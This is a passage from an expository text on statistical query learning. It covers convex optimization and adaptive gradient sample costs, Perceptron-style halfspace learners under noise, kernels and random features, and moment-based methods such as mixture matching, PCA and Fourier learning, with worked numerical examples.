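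Only F, not the loss on each example, has to be smooth or strongly convex, so a regression problem can qualify because its inputs vary enough in every direction. The last row uses the dual gradient method, which is related to gradient descent, because Nesterov's method would need more precise gradients there, and the extra precision needed grows with L/κ. In all four cases, the estimation complexity has the same order as the number of samples that known algorithms need when they have direct access to the data.

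### Losses without a gradient bound

These results depend on the bound G. A loss with a limited range can still be arbitrarily steep. On the interval from 0 to 1, −√w has values between −1 and 0, but its slope is unbounded near 0. Suppose the learner knows only that every loss has values between −1 and 1.

The learner can then avoid gradients, since a single query with φ(z) = f(w, z) estimates F(w). It takes a random walk through K that visits each point w with a frequency proportional to e^(−aF(w)), where a is about 4n/ε, so most of the points it visits nearly minimize F. An error of ε/n in F changes these frequencies by at most a constant factor, so polynomially many queries with a tolerance of order ε/n are enough.

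The centre-of-gravity method is simpler and uses gradients. In one dimension it is bisection: the learner checks the slope at the midpoint of an interval and discards the uphill half. In n dimensions, the learner estimates the gradient at the centre of gravity of the remaining region, cuts the region through that point at right angles to the gradient, and discards the uphill side. Because F is convex, its value anywhere on the discarded side is at least its value at the centre, up to the error η of the gradient estimate.

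Every cut through the centre of gravity removes at least a fraction 1/e of the volume, or about 37 per cent. Shrinking K towards the minimiser w* by a factor θ gives a copy with a fraction θⁿ of the volume, and by convexity F is at most F(w*) + 2θ everywhere in it. Once the remaining region has less volume than this copy, some cut must have removed a point of the copy, and F at the centre of that cut is at most F(w*) + 2θ + η. For ε = 0.1, this takes about 8n steps.

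Feldman and colleagues change the coordinates at every step so that they can estimate the gradient without a bound on its length. An ellipsoid around the region's centre of gravity lies inside the region and covers all of it when enlarged n times. In coordinates that turn this ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1, no gradient is longer than 2, because a steeper loss would leave its range before reaching the edge of the ball. The mean estimator therefore applies. Since the region may extend n times as far as the ball, the gradient must be accurate to order ε/n.

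The centre-of-gravity method needs O(n² log(1/ε)) queries with a tolerance of order ε/n. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 160,000 queries and, ignoring constants, an estimation complexity of a million. Computing the exact centre of gravity is intractable, but random points from the region give a good enough approximation. The best lower bound does not rule out a tolerance of ε/√n, so the estimation complexity could still be n times smaller.

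### The sample cost of adaptive gradients

Gradient descent makes adaptive queries, so its estimation complexity can understate the data it needs. Feldman and colleagues knew of no way to answer all these queries with as little data as ordinary algorithms need, and of no proof that it was impossible. Their 2021 journal version still lists the question first among its open problems.

Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient for each step from a single fresh example. For G = R = 1 it reaches error ε after about 1/ε² examples, which is the best possible. Each of these gradients would be a very inaccurate answer to a statistical query, but the errors average out over the steps. A statistical query learner needs every gradient to be accurate to within about ε, which takes about 1/ε² examples per gradient. With a fresh sample for each of the 1/ε² steps, the total is about 1/ε⁴ examples.

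Reusing one sample and reporting its plain averages can give inaccurate gradients. *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries* (Livni, 2022) describes a convex problem, based on a construction by Idan Amir and colleagues, in which the sample's gradient at the second point is off by a constant with probability 1/2, however large the sample. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, 2024) proved that gradient descent with the standard settings can need on the order of √n examples in dimension n to do better than a trivial error. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) raised this to order n, showing that the excess loss with m examples can be as large as n/m + 1/√m. Taking about m² much smaller steps brings the sample size needed for excess loss ε back down to 1/ε², but Livni notes that the gradients along the way are no more accurate.

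Livni also proved that accurate gradients require more examples. If an arbitrary analyst chooses the points and n is large enough, answering 1/ε² gradient queries to within ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε³ examples. The proof uses a loss with one parameter for every possible statistical query. At a suitable point, its gradient contains the answers to k chosen queries at once, which makes it possible to combine two known attacks on adaptive mechanisms.

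Gradient descent chooses each point w by a fixed rule, so it has less freedom than an arbitrary analyst. Livni built a loss on which its steps still imitate an adaptive analyst, because each estimated gradient moves w to a region where the next gradient answers the analyst's next query. This gives a lower bound of about 1/ε^2.5 samples, assuming that the mechanism computes its answers only from losses and gradients at the points visited so far and that the plain sample averages stay accurate at every step.

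The 2026 mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues does not meet the second assumption, because it reweights the examples. Gradient descent asks about n/ε² queries with a tolerance of order ε, for which their bound of √q/τ + 1/τ² gives about √n/ε² samples. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) implies that no mechanism can do much better against an arbitrary analyst with that many queries. The table compares the options without constants and logarithms:

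| Method | Accurate gradients? | Samples | n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, one pass | No | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| One sample, plain averages, standard steps | No | n/ε + 1/ε² | 1,010,000 |
| Fresh sample for every step | Yes | 1/ε⁴ | 100,000,000 |
| One sample, noisy answers | Yes | √n/ε³ | 100,000,000 |
| One sample, learned weights | Yes | √n/ε² + 1/ε² | 1,010,000 |

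The question appears to be still open for gradient descent itself. Livni's argument turns a lower bound for 1/ε ordinary adaptive queries into one for gradient descent. But the 2026 mechanism answers 1/ε queries with about 1/ε² samples, so without the assumption about plain averages, the argument gives no lower bound stronger than the 1/ε² samples that any learner needs.

The extra steps also increase the number of people needed under local privacy, where every query needs its own group. Running mirror descent through statistical queries takes about (GR/ε)² times as many people as the best purpose-built algorithms. But for losses without a gradient bound, the centre-of-gravity method gave the first locally private algorithm, which needs about n⁴/(ε²α²) people.

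### Ruling out convex relaxations

A statistical query algorithm for convex problems can also be used to prove that certain convex problems do not exist. Feldman and colleagues apply this to k-SAT. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses over N Boolean variables, where each clause is an "or" of k variables or their negations, such as "x₁ or not x₅ or x₇" for k = 3. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. With many random clauses, every assignment violates about a 2⁻ᵏ fraction of them.

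A common way to tell the two kinds of formula apart is a convex relaxation, which replaces each clause C by a convex function f_C on a convex set K in n dimensions and minimises the average of these functions. Suppose K lies in the unit ball and no f_C has a gradient longer than 1. Suppose also that the minimum is at most 0 for every satisfiable formula and above ε for uniformly random clauses. Then n must be very large, by the following argument.

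1. Treat a clause as an example and let D be a distribution over clauses. Gradient descent with about n/ε² queries of tolerance about ε then finds the minimum closely enough to tell the two cases apart.
2. Vitaly Feldman, Will Perkins and Santosh Vempala had constructed, for each assignment, a distribution over clauses that the assignment satisfies. To tell these distributions from uniformly random clauses with t queries, an algorithm needs an estimation complexity of about (N/log t)ᵏ.
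3. So 1/ε² must be at least about (N/log n)ᵏ, and solving for n gives n ≥ 2^(N·ε^(2/k)), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent.

For a fixed k and a fixed gap ε, the dimension is exponential in the number of variables. Even in 2^(N^¼) dimensions, the gap cannot exceed N^(−k/4). If the functions take values between −1 and 1 but have no gradient bound, the centre-of-gravity method replaces gradient descent in step 1. Its estimation complexity of n²/ε² implies that n is at least about ε·N^(k/2).

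The conclusion holds for any algorithm that might solve the relaxation, because the argument rules out the relaxation itself. An older result has the same form. A statistical query algorithm for halfspaces and the lower bound for parity functions together imply that no mapping of n-bit inputs into fewer than 2^Ω(n) dimensions makes all parity functions linearly separable. Jürgen Forster later gave a different and much harder proof of this bound, apparently unaware of the connection.

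The argument does not cover some important relaxations, namely the commonly used hierarchies of linear and semidefinite programs that become larger and more accurate at each level. Each clause counts as one sample, and a formula generally has too few clauses to determine the population minimum of such a program. These relaxations fail because they overfit the clauses, so lower bounds against them require other techniques.

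## Halfspaces, margins and kernel methods

The Perceptron, the earliest algorithm for learning halfspaces, updates its weights after a single misclassified example. A statistical query learner has no access to individual examples, but it can use the average of all the misclassified examples instead, which works just as well. The mean estimator from the previous section estimates this average efficiently.

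### The Perceptron and its margin

A halfspace labels an input x by the side of a hyperplane on which it lies:

c(x) = sign(⟨w*, x⟩ − θ),

where w* is a vector of n weights, θ is a threshold, and the labels are 1 and −1. An extra input coordinate that always equals 1, with weight −θ, does the same job as the threshold, so let θ = 0. Scale w* to length 1 and the inputs to length at most 1. The margin γ is the smallest distance between the hyperplane and any input that occurs under D, so every example (x, y) satisfies y⟨w*, x⟩ ≥ γ. Removing the threshold costs at most half of the margin, as Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) show in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*.

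The Perceptron starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time. Whenever y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0, it counts a mistake and replaces w with w + yx. Each update raises ⟨w*, w⟩ by at least γ. It also changes |w|² by 2y⟨w, x⟩ + |x|², which is at most 1 because the first term is not positive. After M updates, therefore,

Mγ ≤ ⟨w*, w⟩ ≤ |w| ≤ √M,

and M is at most 1/γ². With γ = 0.1 the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whatever the number of dimensions.

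This proof needs only that the vector v = yx has length at most 1 and satisfies ⟨w, v⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨w*, v⟩ ≥ γ, so v does not have to come from an actual example.

### Updating on the average mistake

For the current weights w, let v be the average of yx over all the examples that w gets wrong:

v = E[yx | y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0].

The vector v is an average of vectors of length at most 1, so its length is also at most 1. Similarly, ⟨w, v⟩ is at most 0 because it is an average of numbers that are all at most 0, and ⟨w*, v⟩ is at least γ because it is an average of numbers that are all at least γ. So v counts as a mistake with the same margin, even if no input under D looks like it, and a Perceptron that adds v at each step makes at most 1/γ² updates.

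Suppose w* = (0, 1), w = (1, 0), and w misclassifies two equally likely examples, (−0.6, 0.8) with label 1 and (0.8, −0.6) with label −1. The vectors yx are (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their average is (−0.7, 0.7). Adding this average to w gives (0.3, 0.7), which classifies both examples correctly.

The learner can only estimate v, but Feldman and colleagues show that an estimate within γ/3 is enough. Its inner product with w* is still at least 2γ/3, since w* has length 1. The other two properties involve only w, which the learner knows, so it can move the estimate to the nearest vector that has them. The vectors with both properties form a convex set that contains v, so this never takes the estimate further from v. The number of updates is then at most 9/(4γ²).

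To get v, the learner estimates the probability α of a mistake and the average of yx, counting correctly classified examples as zero, then divides the average by α. It can stop once α is about ε. Otherwise this average must be accurate to within about αγ/3, which for STAT means a tolerance of order εγ. With VSTAT, an estimation complexity of order 1/(γ²ε) is enough, because mistakes are rare when α is small. Earlier versions estimated each coordinate separately, which added a further factor of n. For n = 10,000 and γ = ε = 0.1, the estimation complexity falls from about 100 million to about 1,000, ignoring constants, and the learner makes at most 4.5 million queries.

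At a fixed ε this is 1/γ², the same order as the sample size of a support vector machine, which looks for the halfspace with the largest margin on its training data. The Perceptron can also achieve a large margin on most examples if it counts any example within γ/2 of the current hyperplane as a mistake, even one on the correct side. The number of updates stays of order 1/γ², and at the end all but a fraction ε of the examples lie on the correct side, at least γ/2 from the hyperplane. The same averaging argument applies.

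The dependence on length is a weakness when inputs have many irrelevant bits. Suppose the target is the "or" of 5 bits out of 10,000. When the inputs are scaled to length 1, the natural choice of w* has a margin of about 0.002, so 1/γ² is about 210,000. The Winnow algorithm measures inputs by their largest coordinate and weights by the sum of their absolute values, and it updates the weights by multiplication. Its margin here is 1/11, and its bound on updates is of order 121 × ln 10,000, or roughly 1,100. Winnow needs only plain coordinate queries, and its estimation complexity doesn't depend on n.

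### What noise costs

By Kearns's theorem, the query version of the Perceptron tolerates random classification noise. In its direct form, the correction is short enough to check by hand. With noisy labels, some apparent mistakes are examples that w classifies correctly, and these push w the wrong way. Bylander (1994), in *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise*, added a correction vector to the average of the misclassified examples. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the vector

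g = ½[y − (1 − 2η)·sign(⟨w, x⟩)]x,

up to its sign. The noisy label of x has average (1 − 2η)c(x). Averaged over the noise, g is therefore zero wherever w is right, and (1 − 2η)c(x)x wherever w is wrong. Over the whole distribution, the average of g is 1 − 2η times the quantity that the learner would have measured on clean data.

Noise removes the benefit of rare events, as it does for the conjunction learner. Correctly classified examples contribute vectors that cancel only on average, so the dependence on accuracy rises from 1/ε to 1/ε².

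No efficient statistical query learner can avoid this increase. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that uses about 1/(γ²ε²) samples, whereas a learner with unlimited time needs about 1/(γ²ε). They also prove that at η = 1/3 every statistical query algorithm needs either a tolerance of about εγ^¼, which corresponds to 1/(√γ·ε²) samples, or a number of queries exponential in a power of 1/γ. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm uses 100 million samples, the unlimited learner needs 100,000, and the lower bound is 3 million. The best possible dependence on γ for efficient statistical query algorithms is still open.

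### Halfspaces without a margin

Some natural halfspaces have tiny margins. Testing whether one 30-bit number is larger than another is a halfspace on 60 bits, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on for the first number and their negatives for the second. The normalized margin of these weights is so small that the Perceptron's bound exceeds 10²⁰ updates.

Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala (1996), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions*, removed the margin from the running time. Their modified Perceptron ignores every example that is nearly perpendicular to w. It updates only on a misclassified x whose angle with w has a cosine above σ in absolute value, and the update subtracts from w its component along x:

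w ← w − ⟨w, x̂⟩x̂, where x̂ is x scaled to length 1.

Because w and w* disagree about x, the update never lowers ⟨w*, w⟩, and it multiplies |w|² by less than 1 − σ². A random unit vector satisfies ⟨w*, w⟩ ≥ 1/√n about 16 per cent of the time. From such a start, ln(n)/σ² updates would make w shorter than 1/√n, which is impossible because ⟨w*, w⟩ stays at least 1/√n. So the updates must stop earlier, and this bound does not depend on the margin γ. The learner can try several random starts to find a suitable one.

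When the updates stop, w is right about every input whose cosine with w exceeds σ. This is useful only if enough inputs meet that condition. A linear change of coordinates can give the inputs an average squared projection of 1 on every direction, but a few extremely long inputs can account for most of that average and leave the rest near the hyperplane. The algorithm therefore first removes outliers, the points whose squared projection on some direction is more than B times the average. Removing a small fraction of the points is enough, for a B that is polynomial in n and in the number of bits per coordinate. After the change of coordinates, no remaining input has squared length above Bn, so the squared cosine with any w averages at least 1/(Bn). Since a squared cosine is at most 1, at least a fraction 1/(2Bn) of the inputs have a squared cosine with w of at least 1/(2Bn).

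The learner sets σ accordingly and gets a halfspace that is reliable on a small but not negligible part of the space. It then repeats this on the remaining inputs. After about 2Bn·ln(1/ε) rounds, the remaining inputs have total probability less than ε. The final hypothesis is a list of halfspaces, and each input takes its label from the first one whose reliable region contains it.

All of this fits the statistical query model. Removing outliers and rescaling use no labels, so label noise does not affect them. The learner updates with the average of yx̂ over the confident mistakes instead of a single misclassified example. That average has length at most 1, so its cosine with w is at least as far from 0 as the average of the individual cosines, and its inner product with w* is not negative. *A Survey of Learning Linear Threshold Functions with Noise* (Liu and Huang, 2020) gives the precision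 required. The estimate's cosine with w* can be as low as −σ²/(16√n·ln n). Over ln(n)/σ² updates, this error lowers w·w* by at most 1/(16√n), a small part of its starting value of 1/√n.

The original analysis bounds B by order n⁷b/ε for inputs with b bits per coordinate, which makes the algorithm polynomial but impractical. *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and Kane, 2022) replaces outlier removal with a Forster transform, a linear map after which the inputs, rescaled to length 1, have average squared projection 1/n in every direction. For any w, at least a fraction 1/(2n) of the transformed inputs then have a squared cosine of at least 1/(2n) with w, so the analysis no longer needs B. The map exists unless some subspace of dimension k contains more than a fraction k/n of the points, in which case the algorithm finds such a subspace.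 The number of arithmetic operations no longer depends on b.

The same algorithm handles Massart noise, where the label of each point x is flipped with probability η(x) ≤ η. Under every distribution, it disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of at most η + ε. The best possible rate is the average of η(x), which can be much lower than η, but there is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can get below η in general.

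*A Polynomial-time Rescaling Algorithm for Solving Linear Programs* (Dunagan and Vempala, 2002) gives a method for applications that need a single halfspace instead of a list. The method periodically stretches the space along a promising direction, which widens the margin until the ordinary Perceptron runs quickly.

### Symmetric distributions

If D looks the same in every direction, as the uniform distribution on a sphere does, a halfspace needs none of this machinery. Kearns uses the fact that a guess v disagrees with the target exactly on the two wedges between their hyperplanes, so

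error(v) = (angle between v and w*)/π.

Querying the error of a guess gives its angle with the target's weight vector w*. Querying each of the n coordinate axes therefore gives all the weights, since the i-th weight is cos(π·error(eᵢ)). In three dimensions, errors of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/3 correspond to angles of 60, 45 and 60 degrees, so w* = (0.5, 0.707, 0.5). Kearns asks for a tolerance of ε/n, but about ε/√n is enough. Because the axes are perpendicular, the overall error in w* is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate errors.

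An even simpler learner estimates E[yx]. By symmetry this vector points along w*, and random classification noise scales it by 1 − 2η without changing its direction, so the learner doesn't need to know η. *Rare-Tail Statistics* credits Rocco Servedio with showing that, when the inputs are uniform on the sphere, this averaging method also works under noise that depends on an input's distance from the hyperplane.

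### Kernels and the problem of pairs

Many targets are not halfspaces in the original coordinates. The smallest example is the parity of two bits, written as x₁x₂ with values 1 and −1, because no line separates its two positive inputs from its two negative ones. Adding x₁x₂ as a coordinate makes the parity a halfspace. A feature map ψ sends each input to a longer vector that includes such coordinates, and the learner looks for a halfspace in the new space.

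A kernel is a function K(x, x′) = ⟨ψ(x), ψ(x′)⟩ that gives the inner product of two feature vectors without computing the vectors themselves. For inputs with 1,000 coordinates, (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩)² is the inner product of two vectors with 501,501 coordinates, but computing it takes only about 1,000 multiplications. The Perceptron can run on kernel values alone because its weight vector w is always a sum of vectors yᵢψ(xᵢ), so ⟨w, ψ(x)⟩ is the sum of the corresponding yᵢK(xᵢ, x).

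Support vector machines and kernel regression usually start from the kernel matrix, which holds K(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of training examples. A statistical query is a function of one example, so a single query cannot estimate the average of a function of two. The hypothesis is also a problem because it contains the training examples. There are several ways around these problems.

**Explicit features.** If ψ has a manageable number N of coordinates, the learner can evaluate ψ(x) inside each query and run the Perceptron in N dimensions. The estimation complexity stays at 1/(γ²ε), but each update takes 2N queries, which is about a million for the quadratic kernel above. The feature map of the common Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2), has infinitely many coordinates.

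**Random features.** Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht pointed out in 2007 that the Gaussian kernel is an average of products:

K(x, x′) = E[2cos(⟨r, x⟩ + b)·cos(⟨r, x′⟩ + b)],

where r has independent standard normal coordinates and b is uniform between 0 and 2π. The learner draws k pairs (r, b) and uses √(2/k)·cos(⟨r, x⟩ + b) as its features. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 of them reproduce K for any given pair of inputs to within 0.1, with probability 95 per cent. The draws have nothing to do with the data, so the learner can make them before it asks anything.

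Random features need a formula for the kernel, but a learner that can only evaluate K can instead draw k unlabelled inputs z₁, …, z_k from D, called landmarks, and use K(x, z₁), …, K(x, z_k) as features. Once the landmarks are fixed, each feature depends on one example. The learner can also evaluate K on pairs of landmarks, since it has them all. STAT supplies no inputs, but Kearns allowed a variant of the model with unlabelled inputs, in which his noise theorem still holds. A learner that knows D can also generate its own inputs.

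Few landmarks are enough. Let w* = u + r, where u is a combination of the vectors ψ(zᵢ) and r is perpendicular to all of them. Then u alone classifies x correctly with margin γ/2, unless |⟨r, ψ(x)⟩| exceeds γ/2. As long as more than a fraction ε of inputs are exceptions, each new landmark has a chance above ε of being one, and adding an exception reduces |r|² by at least γ²/4. Since |r|² starts at 1 or less, this can happen at most 4/γ² times. For γ = ε = 0.1 that is 400 times, which takes at most 4,000 draws on average. *Kernels as Features* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2006) turns this idea into an efficient procedure that extracts about 1/γ² features from any kernel, up to logarithmic factors. Blum's *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* therefore compares choosing a kernel to choosing a set of features.

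**Gradient steps.** Let f be the current prediction function and suppose the loss is the squared error. A gradient step of size s in feature space changes the prediction at a point z by

−s·E[(f(x) − y)·K(x, z)],

up to a factor of 2. For a fixed z this is one statistical query, because f is a known function by the time the learner asks. The comparison between pairs of examples has turned into two rounds. Earlier queries average over one example to determine f, and the next query averages over the other. An exact record of f would need its value at every z, however, so in practice the learner still stores f as a combination of random features or landmarks.

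### Regression on fixed features

Once the features ψ₁, …, ψ_k are fixed, least-squares regression needs no rounds at all. It looks for the weights a that minimise the average of (Σaᵢψᵢ(x) − y)² plus a small penalty λ|a|². The solution satisfies

(A + λI)a = b, with Aᵢⱼ = E[ψᵢ(x)ψⱼ(x)] and bᵢ = E[yψᵢ(x)].

The learner can write down every query for A and b before it receives any answers. With 1,000 features, A needs 500,500 queries because it is symmetric, and b needs 1,000. If the feature values lie between −1 and 1, one sample of about 336,000 examples is enough to answer all the queries to within 0.01, with probability 95 per cent.

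The entries of A do not involve labels, so a learner that knows D can calculate them. Only the 1,000 correlational queries in b depend on the target. Lower bounds for correlational queries therefore apply directly to regression with a fixed kernel, though they may not apply to more sophisticated algorithms.

Counting dimensions shows how poorly fixed features approximate parities under the uniform distribution. With values 1 and −1, the 2ⁿ parities are perpendicular unit vectors in the 2ⁿ-dimensional space of functions on n bits. Any k fixed features span at most k dimensions, so the squared lengths of the parities' projections onto that span add up to at most k. Averaged over all parities, the best linear combination of the features therefore accounts for at most a fraction k/2ⁿ of a parity's variance. With 30 bits and a million features, that is about 0.1 per cent. This argument does not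 cover a neural network that adapts its features to the labels.

### No kernel separates all parities

Classification, unlike regression, requires only the right sign, but a map that makes every parity a halfspace still needs a number of dimensions N that is exponential in n, as the previous section noted. Otherwise a learner could apply the map inside its queries, run the algorithm of Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala, and learn parities with far fewer queries than they require. A kernel that separates the parities, whatever its dimension, must have an exponentially small margin γ, because it yields about 1/γ² landmark features, on which the Perceptron needs resources polynomial in 1/γ.

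Forster's 2002 proof of the dimension bound uses no learning algorithm, but it introduced the transform that now speeds up the learning of halfspaces.

1. Let χ_S(x) be the parity on the subset S, with values 1 and −1, and let w_S be a unit vector with χ_S(x)⟨w_S, ψ(x)⟩ > 0 for every x. After a tiny shift of the points, if necessary, a Forster transform exists. It makes every ψ(x) a unit vector and gives the points an average squared projection of 1/N on every direction, without changing any sign.
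2. Let T be the sum of χ_S(x)⟨w_S, ψ(x)⟩ over all S and all x. Each term equals |⟨w_S, ψ(x)⟩|, which is at least ⟨w_S, ψ(x)⟩² because both vectors have length 1. So T ≥ 4ⁿ/N.
3. The parities are perpendicular, so their 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ table of values stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2^(n/2). This caps T at 2^(n/2)·2ⁿ.
4. Together the two bounds give N ≥ 2^(n/2).

The margin bound has a shorter proof that doesn't need the transform. If every term in T is at least γ, then T ≥ γ·4ⁿ, and step 3 gives γ ≤ 2^(−n/2). For 100-bit inputs, a kernel that separates all parities has at least 10¹⁵ dimensions and a margin of at most 10⁻¹⁵.

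These bounds apply to a single kernel that has to work for every parity. If the hidden subset has at most three of the 100 bits, 166,751 features are enough, one per candidate subset, and the feature space of the kernel (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩)³ contains all of them.

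## Moment methods and other techniques built on averages

The features of a polynomial kernel are products of input coordinates. A moment is the average of such a product over the data distribution. E[x₁] has order 1, E[x₁x₂] has order 2 and E[x₁²x₃x₇] has order 4. Many methods fit a model to unlabelled data using only its moments.

### Moments of unbounded data

If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, so does every product of coordinates, and the learner can estimate each moment with a single query. Otherwise the learner must first scale or truncate the data, which can require a much smaller tolerance.

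Suppose x has the standard normal distribution and the learner wants to estimate E[x⁴], which is 3, to within 0.1. It can clip x to the range from −5 to 5, which changes the average by less than 0.0001, and query x⁴/625. The tolerance must then be 0.1/625 = 0.00016, which gives an estimation complexity of 39 million. But x⁴ has a standard deviation of only 9.8, so an average over 9,600 examples is typically off by 0.1 or less.

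Feldman (2016), in *Dealing with Range Anxiety in Mean Estimation via Statistical Queries*, removed most of this gap with VSTAT, whose error shrinks for rare events. His algorithm finds the bulk of the distribution by binary search, then splits the remaining range into intervals and queries each one. Within an interval, distances from the centre differ by at most a factor of 2. Values about 2ⁱ standard deviations (σ) from the centre occur with probability at most about 4⁻ⁱ, so VSTAT(t) estimates their scaled average to within about 2⁻ⁱ/√t. Undoing the scaling multiplies this error by 2ⁱσ, which gives σ/√t for every interval. With about log t intervals, the total error is about σ·log t/√t, close to that of an average over t examples. The learner needs only a loose upper bound on E[φ²], not the value of σ.

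### Matching the moments of a mixture

Moment matching means choosing parameters so that the model's moments agree with the estimated ones. Karl Pearson introduced the method in 1894, when he split a set of crab measurements into two normal populations.

In a simplified version of his problem, each x comes from a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is a with probability w and b otherwise, and the learner has to find a, b and w.

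1. Write x = u + g, where u is the centre (a or b) and g is standard normal noise. The learner queries M₁ = E[x], M₂ = E[x²] and M₃ = E[x³]. Subtracting the known contribution of the noise gives the moments of u, which are m₁ = M₁, m₂ = M₂ − 1 and m₃ = M₃ − 3M₁.
2. Since u is always a or b, (u − a)(u − b) = 0. With s = a + b and p = ab, this becomes u² = su − p. Averaging this equation gives m₂ = s·m₁ − p. Multiplying it by u first and then averaging gives m₃ = s·m₂ − p·m₁.
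3. These are two linear equations in s and p. Their solution is s = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) and p = s·m₁ − m₂.
4. The centres a and b are the two roots of z² − sz + p = 0, and w = (m₁ − b)/(a − b).

For example, suppose the answers are M₁ = 1, M₂ = 4 and M₃ = 8. Then m₁ = 1, m₂ = 3 and m₃ = 5, so s = 1 and p = −2. The centres are −1 and 2, and w = (1 − 2)/(−1 − 2) = 1/3. Only the three moments come from data, and the rest is arithmetic. (Pearson did not know the variances either, and his equations led to a polynomial of degree nine.)

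Errors grow when the centres are close together, because the learner divides by m₂ − m₁², the variance of u, which is then small. Suppose the true centres are 0.1 and −0.1 with equal weights, so that m₁ = 0, m₂ = 0.01 and m₃ = 0. If the only error is 0.001 in the third moment, the learner finds centres at 0.162 and −0.062 with weights of 28 and 72 per cent. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 15 million examples, since x³ has a variance of about 15.

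In n dimensions there are n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/24 different products of four coordinates, or 4,421,275 when n = 100. If the coordinates lie between −1 and 1, one sample of about 380,000 examples is enough to estimate all these fourth-order moments to within 0.01, with probability 95 per cent. Computing the products for the whole sample takes more than a trillion multiplications. The number of moments of order k is roughly nᵏ/k!, so the method becomes impractical for distributions whose low moments match those of a Gaussian, because it must then use higher-order moments.

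### Principal components

Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the data vary most, needs only second moments. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and length at most 1. (If the mean is not zero, n queries are enough to estimate it.) The variance in direction v is vᵀCv, where C = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix, so the direction of greatest variance is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue.

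The direct method queries every entry of C, then computes the eigenvectors of C from the answers alone. Because C is symmetric, this takes n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 5,050 for n = 100. Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005) used this method in *Practical Privacy* to analyse private records through noisy sums.

Power iteration uses adaptive queries instead. It starts with a random unit vector v and repeatedly replaces it with

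Cv = E[(v·x)x],

scaled back to length 1. The learner knows v, so each coordinate of (v·x)x is a function of one example, and a step takes n queries. Multiplying by C stretches each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 0.4 and all the others are at most 0.2, every step at least doubles the weight of the top direction relative to the rest. In 100 dimensions, a random start typically has a component of about 0.1 along the top direction. With exact answers, ten steps bring v to within one degree of it, for 1,000 queries. In 10,000 dimensions, 14 steps take 140,000 queries, compared with 50 million for the whole matrix.

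Power iteration needs more precise answers, however. In 10,000 dimensions, the random start has a component of only about 0.01 along the top direction, and one step shrinks it to 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. An error of that size in the opposite direction can cancel it, so the learner has to estimate the vector E[(v·x)x] to within less than 0.004, which requires an estimation complexity of more than 62,500. Larger errors are acceptable when querying the whole matrix C. Since xxᵀ, read as a vector of n² numbers, has length at most 1, Kashin's representation gives C to within 0.02 at an estimation complexity of about 2,500, ignoring constants. This determines the top direction to within 7 degrees but takes 200 million queries.

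### Low-degree polynomials and shallow circuits

With labels, the learner can estimate the average of the label times a product of coordinates. Let the n input bits be uniform, with values 1 and −1. Every function f with values 1 and −1 is then a weighted sum of parities,

f(x) = Σ f̂(S)χ_S(x), with f̂(S) = E[f(x)χ_S(x)],

where χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. The squares of the weights f̂(S) add up to 1. For example, the majority of three bits is

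½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Dropping the last term removes a quarter of the total squared weight, but the sign of the remaining sum still equals the majority on every input.

*Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993) proved that small shallow circuits have almost all of their squared weight on small sets S. These circuits have polynomially many "and", "or" and "not" gates in a fixed number of layers, and a gate may have any number of inputs. The proof uses Johan Håstad's switching lemma. Fixing most of the input bits at random almost always reduces such a circuit to a very simple function, whereas a parity on many bits remains a parity on the bits that are left.

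The learning algorithm follows directly from this fact. It queries f̂(S) for every set S of at most k bits, receives answers v_S, and outputs the sign of g(x) = Σ v_S χ_S(x). This sign can be wrong only where g differs from f by at least 1, so the error is at most

E[(f − g)²] ≤ (squared weight of f on sets larger than k) + Nτ²,

where N is the number of queries. With n = 100 and k = 3, N is 166,751. If the large sets have a squared weight of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.00055 keeps the total error below about 0.1, at an estimation complexity of 3.3 million.

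For shallow circuits, k has to grow as a power of log n that depends on the number of layers. The number of queries is at most about nᵏ, which is more than polynomial but far less than 2ⁿ. With n = 100 and k = 10, the method needs about 2 × 10¹³ queries. It also relies on the uniform distribution, under which different parities are uncorrelated.

### Clustering and mixtures by repeated queries

The k-means algorithm divides data into k clusters, each with a centre. It repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. In the version by Blum and colleagues, the learner never finds out which cluster a particular point belongs to. For each centre, it queries the probability that a random point is nearest to that centre, and the average of each coordinate with all other points counted as zero. Dividing these averages by the probability gives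 the new centre. With 5 clusters in 20 dimensions, a step takes 5 + 100 = 105 queries. Small clusters are a problem because if a cluster holds 1 per cent of the data, an error of 0.001 in its probability changes the divisor by 10 per cent.

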